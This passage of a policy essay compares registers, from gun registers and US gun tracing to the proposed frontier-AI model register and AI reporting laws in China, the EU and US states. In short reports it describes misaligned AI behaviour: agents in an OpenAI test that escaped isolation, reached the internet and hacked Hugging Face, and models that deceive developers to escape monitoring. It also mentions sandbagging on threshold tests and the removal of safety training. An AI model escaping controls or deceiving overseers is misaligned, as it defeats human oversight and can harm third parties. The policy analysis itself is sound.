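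Researchers disagree on whether the register saved lives. Killings with rifles and shotguns fell while it existed, but they had been falling since the 1970s. In a 2011 study of homicides from 1974 to 2004, Étienne Blais and two colleagues linked the 1995 law to a drop in gun killings. Caillin Langmann, an emergency doctor, analysed a similar period in 2012 and found no effect. Each result depends on how the study separates the law's effect from the earlier trend.

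Even a clear fall in gun deaths after 1995 would not show that registration worked, because the same law also introduced licensing. Licensing seems more likely to have prevented deaths, since it can stop a dangerous person from buying a gun. Most gun deaths in Canada are suicides, and registering a gun does not stop its owner from using it. The register more plausibly helped the police, who could learn which guns to remove from a violent home. They consulted the system thousands of times a day, although many of those searches ran automatically whenever an officer looked up a name.

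Parliament abolished the long-gun register in April 2012 and ordered the destruction of its records. Quebec went to court to keep the entries for its own residents, lost five to four in the Supreme Court in 2015, and then set up its own register. Owners still needed licences, and handguns remained on the federal register. Gun killings rose after 2013, but handguns accounted for much of the increase, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of repeal.

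In 2020 Canada banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms. Some of these had been ordinary long guns, and the government had no list of who owned them. Supporters of a register could fairly complain that its absence made the ban harder to enforce, but opponents had always feared that a register would help a government take guns away.

### Tracing a rifle without a register

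The same fear shaped American law. Federal rules require a register of machine guns and a few other weapons, but a 1986 law forbids the government to make rules setting up a register of ordinary guns, their owners or their sales. Police can still trace most guns, because the Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed makers and importers to put a serial number on each one and licensed dealers to record every buyer.

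The attempt to kill Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 shows how this works. A Secret Service sniper killed the gunman, who had no identification on him, so investigators sent the details of his rifle to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) National Tracing Center in West Virginia.

In an ordinary trace, staff there ask the manufacturer where it sent the gun with that serial number. The manufacturer's records identify a wholesaler, whose records identify a shop. The shop finds the form the buyer filled in and gives staff the buyer's name. A dealer must answer within 24 hours. Private businesses hold these records and share only the information a particular trace requires.

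The shop that sold the Butler rifle had closed. Dealers who go out of business must send their records to ATF, so staff there searched the shop's records and identified the buyer within about half an hour. He was the gunman's father, who had bought the rifle in 2013 and sold it to his son ten years later.

A trace therefore usually ends with the first person to buy the gun from a shop. Federal law does not require private sellers to keep records, so if a gun has changed hands several times, the police may find only a buyer who last had it years ago. That buyer has no general duty to explain where the gun went, whereas the registered keeper of a British car must tell the police who was driving. In Butler the buyer was a close relative, which made the next step easy.

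ATF has recently handled more than 600,000 trace requests a year, up from about 490,000 in 2020. It identified a buyer for roughly three-quarters of the guns that American police submitted between 2017 and 2021. These records are hard to compare with the Canadian register because they show who first bought a gun, while the register was meant to show who currently owned it. But scattered records do most of what a central list could do to help police get from a gun at a crime scene to a lead.

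People disagree about how scattered these records are. By late 2021 ATF had collected more than 900 million records from closed dealers, and gun-rights groups say this archive is effectively a register. ATF replies that it stores the records as images that cannot be searched by owner's name, so staff have to page through them to find a serial number. In 2016 the GAO found that ATF had not always followed the limits on keeping such information in two of the four data systems it examined. Congress has, in effect, deliberately made the archive inconvenient to use. That slows tracing, but it also means that an official would have to do an enormous amount of work to compile a list of gun owners, an obstacle that the Dutch register of 1938 did not have.

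Canada has since moved towards the American approach. Since May 2022, its gun shops have had to record each sale of an ordinary rifle or shotgun and keep the record for at least 20 years. The police normally need a court's permission to see these records.

### When parts count as a gun

Tracing a gun starts with its serial number. Federal law has generally let people make a gun for their own use without one. This mattered little while making a gun took real skill. Then companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts. They argued that a kit was not yet a firearm, so they put no serial number on it and did not check or record the buyer. Police reported about 1,600 of these unmarked weapons, known as ghost guns, to ATF in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF could trace only around 1% of them to a buyer.

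In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated some gun kits as firearms, so sellers had to get a licence, put serial numbers on the kits and keep sales records. Makers, owners and gun-rights groups sued. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule, an appeals court largely agreed, and the case reached the Supreme Court as Bondi v. VanDerStok.

The Gun Control Act defines a firearm as a weapon that will fire a shot, is designed to fire one, or "may readily be converted" to fire one. The definition also covers the frame or receiver, the central part that holds the others together and normally carries the serial number. The Court had to decide how unfinished a weapon, frame or receiver could be and still meet this definition.

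In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that people often name an unfinished object after what it will become, as when a novelist calls a draft a novel or someone calls an IKEA table a table while it is still in its box. The law includes starter pistols, which cannot fire a bullet until somebody alters them, so Congress must have meant to cover at least some things that need further work.

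Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He argued that the definition did not cover unfinished frames, because the words about ready conversion appear in the part on whole weapons but not in the part on frames and receivers. He also worried that the majority's reasoning, applied to similar terms in other gun laws, might make a common rifle count as a machine gun because someone could convert it. His reading of the text is fair, but it would let a seller escape the whole system by leaving the last small step to the customer.

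The majority held only that some kits clearly count as firearms under the law, which was enough to uphold the rule because the challengers had attacked it as a whole. The Court left harder cases for later. Sellers can still try to make a kit just incomplete enough not to count, much as drone makers aimed for 249 grams.

The ruling also does not help when there is no seller. A person with a 3D printer can make the main parts of a gun from a free design file, without any dealer handling them. Since 2018, New Jersey has made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun makers. This law controls access, as the rules on pathogens do, but a file already on the internet cannot be locked away like a pathogen in a laboratory freezer.

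## The proposal for a national register of frontier AI models

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, so a register of these models could start with their makers, as aircraft registers do. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed such a register four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the details in 2024, and Hadfield restated the case in 2026.

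The three texts make much the same proposal. Before releasing a model above a threshold, the developer would tell a government office how large the model is, how it was made, what it can do and what tests the developer has run. The office would keep nearly all of this confidential. It would not set a safety standard or receive the model's weights or training data. Buyers would be allowed to use a model above the threshold only if it was on the register.

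### What developers would disclose

In 2023 the proposed threshold was slightly above GPT-4's abilities. Hadfield explains that it marked the point beyond which governments knew only what companies chose to tell them, not an estimate of where danger begins, and she expected it to change. McKernon and colleagues suggest several thresholds and would register a model that crosses any of them. One is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Another is 10²³ FLOP, for models that specialise in risky fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

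The proposed form asks for the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and the training compute, each accurate to within 10%. It also asks for a general description of the model's design, its security measures and how the developer watches for misuse after release. Developers must report the results of any safety tests they have run, but the proposal doesn't require them to run tests.

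Hadfield wants developers to disclose the nature and sources of their training data. McKernon and colleagues would at first ask only for the amount and type, because developers guard their sources closely and can face lawsuits over them. This would avoid conflict with the industry, but it would omit the sources, which an official investigating copyright or privacy would most want to know.

One product name can cover many models. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family and submit a full new form only when a version exceeds the previous largest by 20% in size, training compute or data. For other versions, the developer would report only the name. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family to save paperwork, every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the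 most capable one. Developers would check their entries twice a year, because quarterly updates would be burdensome and yearly ones would soon be out of date.

A developer that failed to register would be fined a share of its annual turnover, because a fixed fine large enough to deter a big company could ruin a university group. But the main penalty would be losing customers. The 2023 proposal made it unlawful for anyone, including private individuals, to use an unregistered model above the threshold. The later texts concentrate on businesses, and McKernon and colleagues see little point in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot. The ban on using unregistered models also reaches foreign developers, since a government can fine their local customers. A public website would show only whether a model was on the register.

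### One model, from training to suspension

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with twice the threshold amount of compute. The company doesn't have to tell anyone yet. Its staff spend six months testing Heron and using it to write their own software.

The company fills in the form before selling access to Heron. One worrying test result is that Heron can find security flaws in some widely used programs. The office can demand a missing figure, but it cannot use this result as a reason to refuse the entry. The office gives Heron an identifier and adds it to the public website.

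A bank wants to use Heron to answer customers' letters. Its lawyers look up the identifier before signing the contract, and its software checks again each time it sends Heron a request. Hadfield suggests checking this often as one possible design. A few months later, Heron's developer releases a version that is 10% larger and reports only the new version's name. The next version is 40% larger than the original and more than 20% larger than the one before, so the developer has to complete the whole form again.

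Then a rival developer discloses that its own, similar model can break into a bank's computers without human help. Heron's developer has never tested Heron for this ability, so the office suspends its registration. The next time the bank's software checks the registration, it finds the suspension and stops sending requests to Heron. Thousands of other customers' systems do the same within minutes. Suspending the registration acts as the off-switch, without an inspector having to visit anyone.

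The register has limits. Heron still works on the developer's own computers, and the developer's staff can keep using it. If the developer had published the weights, law-abiding businesses would stop using their copies, but criminals would ignore the register.

Constant checking would also make buyers' software depend on the register's website. If the site went down, the software would have to stop using Heron or carry on without an answer. One broken server could disrupt a large part of the economy if the software stopped, but if it carried on, anyone who could block the site could defeat a suspension. The same problem arises when web browsers check whether a site's security certificate is still valid, and many load the page anyway if they get no answer.

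None of the three texts explains who could order a suspension, what evidence they would need or how the developer could appeal. Hadfield writes only that the risks would have to be "significant enough", which is an unwritten safety standard. The promise that developers have no standard to meet therefore holds only until an official orders a suspension.

### The argument for a register

The case that runs through the three texts has four premises and a conclusion:

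1. Governments normally keep registers of things that matter a great deal to the public.
2. Governments cannot regulate what they cannot see.
3. The most capable AI models matter a great deal, and outsiders know little about how developers make them or what they can do.
4. Confidential disclosure costs developers little.
5. Governments should therefore require developers to register models above a threshold.

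Registers are common, but some of the examples fit the proposal poorly. Hadfield et al. (2023) mention companies that handle nuclear material and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which in the United States generally need permission, not just registration. Governments also leave many important things unregistered. There is no official list of spreadsheets or operating systems, though banks and hospitals depend on them, and Congress has forbidden a general register of guns. The precedents show that registering AI models would be reasonable, but not that deciding against it would be strange.

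Governments can regulate some things they cannot see. Fraud is illegal even though nobody keeps a register of planned frauds, and courts can punish a developer after its model has done harm. Officials who want to act earlier do need information, but they can get some of it by paying for access to a model and testing it. Hadfield points out that testers can find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm when they ask about suicide, but not how often real users ask, which filters affect the answers, or whether the developer has changed the model since the test.

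Guha and colleagues give a more modest and more convincing reason for tracking models. If two hospitals report a dangerous error, an official needs to know whether they were using the same model and which developer to call. A register gives each model an agreed name. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on making AI systems comply with the law, also lists model identification and registration as useful measures. But matching reports to models requires only an identifier and a contact address, far less than the proposed form would require.

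One reason AI models are hard to understand is that companies keep their methods secret. A register would reduce that secrecy by requiring disclosure, though companies already publish more than they did in 2023, partly because some laws require it. The other reason is that developers do not fully understand their own models. A register would not help with this, because a developer cannot report an ability or a flaw it hasn't found. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, and the model then advised users who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

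Experts also disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe AI threatens humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks this is ridiculous. Hadfield argues that governments can start collecting information without deciding who is right, which is sensible as long as the information is easy to collect.

A large developer could probably fill in most of the form cheaply, because it already knows its model's size and test results. None of the three texts estimates the cost in money, though, and Canada's gun register cost far more than promised. But that register had to list millions of guns, while an AI register might have only a few dozen entries. The government's main expense would probably be expert staff. McKernon and colleagues also keep the cost down by leaving out information that developers would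 resist disclosing, such as where their data comes from and where their computers are. Finding out whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build would take much more work than filling in this form.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if officials could check the information and do something useful with it.

### Whether officials could use the information

The American government has had trouble listing its own AI. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to count its system for scanning travellers' faces as AI. About thirty Stanford students had spent more than a year compiling an earlier inventory of the same kind.

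Frontier models are much easier to list, because there are few of them and their makers advertise them. Checking the entries is harder, because an official reading a form can't tell whether the developer has left out a test with embarrassing results. If the threshold depended on test scores, a developer could also adjust a model to do badly on those tests while keeping its abilities.

Supporters reply that officials would learn by doing the work. Hadfield calls the register a "seed crystal" for later regulators. For the same reason, McKernon and colleagues want the government to run it with little outside help, and they point to the trouble that followed when American aviation regulators let Boeing do part of its own safety certification. Some evidence also suggests that registration makes companies more careful. Guha and colleagues cite research that found hedge funds misreported less after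 they had to register.

They also suggest that developers register each safety test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials. Each entry would include the data and the measure of success, and registration would prevent developers from hiding tests that went badly. This would improve the proposal with little extra work.

Cuéllar helped write both the 2023 proposal and this critique of it, and the two are compatible. Guha and colleagues think registration is most useful when it helps officials make a particular decision. The proposal mentions enforcing export controls and limits on biological weapons but doesn't explain which entries on the form would help with either.

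### A step towards licensing

Critics who expect a national register to lead to licensing have understood the proposal correctly. McKernon and colleagues deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the measures it would make possible, along with government audits, limits on who may use the most powerful models and compulsory off-switches. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues also called registration a foundation for licensing wherever the public wanted it.

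Friedman's account of how registration turns into licensing also fits AI better than it fits cars, because the AI industry has something closer to a guild. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to consider licensing as part of a larger set of rules. Large companies can afford to comply with such rules, but their smaller competitors may not be able to.

Free-market critics object to the haste as well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* warns of "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation, in which governments act before they understand the problem or even know whether there is one. Supporters can reply that a register would help governments understand the problem before they regulate. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing for now because safety tests are too immature to base it on, and they want to collect information first. To make this commitment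 credible, legislators could set the register to expire after a few years unless they voted to renew it.

The American government has been wary of anything resembling a licence. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share frontier models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order expressly rules out using it to justify compulsory licensing or approval before release.

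### Small developers and open-weight models

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarizes work by Guha and colleagues, warns that licensing could hurt developers with few resources and strengthen a handful of rich companies. It adds that many such concerns also apply to registration. Guha and colleagues also note that much of what outsiders know about large models comes from research on open ones. A register that slowed this research could leave officials knowing less than before.

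A high threshold resolves most of this, because nearly all small developers fall far below it. However, the lower threshold for risky fields could cover a university group training a biology model. There are good reasons to register that model, but the group is unlikely to have a compliance department.

Open-weight models are a bigger difficulty. Before the trillion-parameter open releases of 2026, Hadfield wrote that they did not yet count as frontier models because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so comparing parameters is guesswork, but the best open-weight models are now clearly more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and would be above the threshold first proposed.

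It is less certain that they would exceed the newer threshold. McKernon and colleagues set it at a trillion active parameters, meaning those the model uses at any one time. Some very large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, so they could fall below this threshold and qualify only if they exceeded the one for training compute.

An entry for an open-weight model would show officials who released it, but suspending the entry would not delete any copies. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for internal use should have to check the register. If it doesn't have to, the off-switch largely won't work on open-weight models. If it does, officials need a way to find out what software a company runs on its own machines.

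People can also change a model after downloading it. McKernon and colleagues cite the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from one of Meta's models. The original developer's entry in the register would not describe the altered version. Officials can most easily prevent harm from an open-weight model before its release, while the developer still has the only copy, but giving them the power to stop the release would be licensing.

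### Models that stay inside the company

Heron's developer used the model for six months before registering it. McKernon and colleagues chose this timing because a developer cannot yet describe what a model can do early in training, and may never release many of its experimental models. They accept that a model could do harm before release, for instance if its developer lost control of it during testing or someone stole the weights. They expect governments to want earlier information in the long run, but think collecting it would require far more staff and cooperation.

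Other registers start earlier. McKernon and colleagues note that drug companies must register new drugs with the FDA before clinical trials, and that pesticide makers must register their products before manufacturing them. The nuclear rules require a new plant's design as soon as a government decides to build it.

The delay also undermines one of the aims that Hadfield and colleagues set out in 2023, which was for governments to know who was training the most capable models. The register can't show this if developers only have to register at release. Hadfield and colleagues also hoped the register would expose people who avoided it, which could work for an unregistered model on public sale but not for one that a company or criminal group runs privately.

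A short notice at the start of training would fix much of this. It could contain just the developer's name and the planned training compute, which the developer already knows, and the full form could follow before release. Developers determined to hide would still not file, but officials would learn about law-abiding companies that use powerful models internally for months.

### A target for spies

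A register would put sensitive information about every leading developer in one place, so a spy could get all of it in a single break-in. McKernon and colleagues take this risk seriously, and cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office by hackers based in China, which affected 22.1 million records.

The proposal limits what a thief could learn from the register by collecting less information. The form leaves out the addresses of data centres and asks about the model's design only in general terms, so that nobody could copy the model from the description. Developers do not submit the weights, which are the most valuable thing to steal. The test results and security plans would still be useful to an attacker because they could reveal which safeguards had failed. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive reports at the developer's offices and keeping only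 a summary.

### The power to switch off a model

This register would list companies and their products, so it would not give a government a list of people to round up, as the Dutch population register did. The danger comes from the government's power to suspend a model. Millions of people use chatbots to look things up and to write. A government that disliked a chatbot's answers about its leader could threaten to suspend the model, and the developer might change the answers to avoid a dispute. Since the register would be confidential, the public might never find out.

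*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers a similar objection to a much stronger measure, a ban on research leading to AI that is smarter than humans. It argues that governments already ban some dangerous technologies, and that one more ban would not lead to totalitarianism any more than nuclear treaties did. A register restricts much less than a ban, so this reply might seem to settle the objection.

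A power to suspend is milder than a ban but easier to abuse in one respect, because an official can choose which company to punish, while a ban applies to every company. A law could limit suspension to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and require published reasons and a quick court hearing. None of the three proposals includes these limits, though American developers would probably challenge a suspension in court anyway.

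Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that society may need to monitor privately owned computers. This would be far more intrusive than a register of a few dozen commercial models, which would not require such monitoring. Their main concern is that someone could create a conscious digital mind and mistreat it without anyone knowing. They don't base the suggestion on existing state systems for registering people and tracking dangerous technologies. To protect privacy, they imagine an AI inspector that reports any crime it finds and forgets everything else. They also thought it was too early to call for government regulation.

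### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is powerful in the way electricity is. They expect its effects to spread over decades as organisations learn to use it, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to control who has capable models. Hadfield disagrees. She thinks that if AI develops as its builders expect, it will disrupt the legal system itself, so ordinary methods of regulation will not be enough.

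The case for a register doesn't depend on her being right about this, because governments also register normal technologies such as cars, pesticides and pacemakers. The view that AI is a normal technology is a better argument about what to register than about whether to have a register. If the harm depends mostly on how people use a model, it may be more useful to list a hospital's diagnostic system or a bank's lending software than the underlying model.

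Hadfield's answer also uses the example of electricity. Governments regulate the power supply as well as the appliances, because every appliance depends on it. The comparison works well when thousands of products share a faulty model, since officials with only a list of products could take a long time to notice what the failures had in common. It works less well for a biased hiring tool, because the bias may come from the employer's own records, in which case the model's register entry would show nothing wrong.

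## AI registration and reporting laws in China, Europe and the United States

Several governments now make AI companies register or report, but none has set up the register of models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023. China lists AI services that the public can use. The European Union requires companies to notify it of individual models, and has planned a separate database for AI used in sensitive work such as hiring. New York has begun to list companies.

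### China: services that reach the public

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules cover short-video feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). In January 2023, China extended the requirement to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual characters. It applies to both the company running such a service and the company supplying the technology.

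This first kind of filing requires fairly little. According to a 2024 survey by Convergence Analysis, a research group, the company gives its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and its own report on the algorithm's risks. It can file shortly after launch. The public can look up the company and a short description of the algorithm, but not the risk report.

Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023 and are much more demanding. A company offering the public its own chatbot must apply to its provincial office before launch, and the national regulator makes the final decision. It must test the model first. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions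 and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so that a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

Chinese officials call this procedure filing, but a company cannot launch its service until they accept the application. In Friedman's terms it is licensing.

An app that only sends its users' questions to a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler procedure, which officials call registration, at a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the number of registered apps more than doubled in ten months.

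Each app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a shopping app can then find out which company's model produced it, even if the shop's staff don't know.

The totals don't show how many services have avoided the system. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against AI misuse, including unfiled services, and said the first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That suggests that rule-breaking is widespread and the regulator is willing to act, but the figure covers fraud, fake videos and other offences as well as failures to file.

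Convergence Analysis concluded that the Chinese register was mainly a tool for keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Whether a service must register depends on its influence over the public, which supports this reading. The generative AI rules exempt models that a company or laboratory develops but does not offer to the public in China. A public chatbot that writes greeting cards therefore needs a filing number, but a model that could help design a pathogen does not as long as only its developer uses it.

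### The European Union: a notice and a database

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, and the Commission tells them in its guidance to estimate the total compute before they start. The notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training, whereas under the academic proposal it would not arrive until release.

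A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject this argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on, for example, its test results or number of users. The developer of a model with this status must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the technical documents behind it stay confidential.

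These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The best public evidence of cooperation so far is which companies signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. These decisions are weak evidence of whether a company will notify the Commission, because notification is compulsory even for companies that reject the code.

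The Act's database covers particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Companies must register these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of them. Convergence Analysis describes the database as little more than a contact directory, because the Act's demanding rules on testing and record keeping are in other parts of it. The public will be able to read most entries, but those on policing, migration and border control go into a section that only regulators can see, even though people have few other ways of learning about these uses.

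In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to move the date to December 2027 for systems like those above. Companies that work in a listed field but decide that their product is not high-risk must enter that decision in the database. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement, but the agreement kept it. That was sensible, because officials would otherwise have had no easy way to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

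### Washington's short-lived reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry.

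Developers had to report planned and current training runs, who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. In practice it would take perhaps a month, because chips sit idle much of the time until data reaches them.

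According to Convergence Analysis, no existing model had reached the threshold when the order was signed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The episode provides almost no evidence on whether such reports are useful, but it does show that a register based on one president's order can easily disappear, whereas ending Canada's gun register took an act of Parliament.

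### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to fill the gap, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. The Act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All developers covered by the Act must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

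California's law requires developers to report when something goes wrong, but the state has no register of the companies that should be reporting. The law firm Davis Polk, which compared the law with New York's, notes that California does not require developers to file a statement of identity, as New York does. The lack of a register is a small problem for now because so few companies are involved.

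Legislators amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act substantially after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The version she signed defined the developers it covered partly by how much they had spent on computing. It also covered companies that spent at least $5 million on distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and signed it on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version uses California's two thresholds and has no distillation clause. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that the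 $500 million revenue test replaced the test of computing costs.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three people officials can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company needs to list only owners of 50% or more, so many will have no owners to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the office's running costs.

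The statement does not have to mention any models, so New York will have a register of developers but not of their models. The public will be able to see which developers have filed, but not the contact details. Developers must describe their models in reports on their own websites, so an official tracing a fault will have to gather the information from several companies' sites.

The text does not let officials refuse a properly completed statement, so this is registration in Friedman's sense. However, the office can make further rules and may consider requiring more information. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul was already saying the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

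The register opened on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must join by 1 January 2027. It is too early to judge compliance. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. If a developer fails to send a required document, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She has set up a unit to enforce the law.

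### What counts as an incident

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states define these incidents in the same way, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nuclear rules treat the loss of material as an emergency in itself, because someone could use the material to make a weapon. Stolen weights are even harder to recover, so a report that comes after the harm is of limited use.

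The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. This definition may be hard to apply, as a case from July 2026 shows. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face.

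Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or found a gap that nobody had closed, but an official would surely want to hear about the case either way.

Both laws require some reporting on models that stay inside the company, which the academic proposal would have missed. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York keeps these summaries and incident reports confidential, though its office may pass them to other government bodies. Narayan suggests that states could share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states with no such law.

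Incident reporting is patchier elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing lessons from near misses.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York do not require developers to hire an outsider to check their reports. SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. Auditors can ask to see test results that a developer left out of its reports. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect have a mixed record in finance, so the value of these audits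 will depend heavily on who qualifies to conduct them.

### The federal bills

Congress may replace or add to these state laws. In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a company would be able to challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

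*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three major US federal proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
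- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. The other two bills would let officials stop a model without requiring every developer to get permission first, which is closer to the off-switch Hadfield wants. None of the three is law, and each would need the president's signature.

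Congress may skip a modest register, because a separate duty to send in a form looks minor if officials can already enter a company and block its model. Officials would still need some way of knowing which companies to visit.

### How training compute adds up

Most of these laws depend on a count of arithmetic operations, and anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the total:

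training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the computer performs roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

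6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but 38% of the American one, which is 10²⁶ operations. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

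| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
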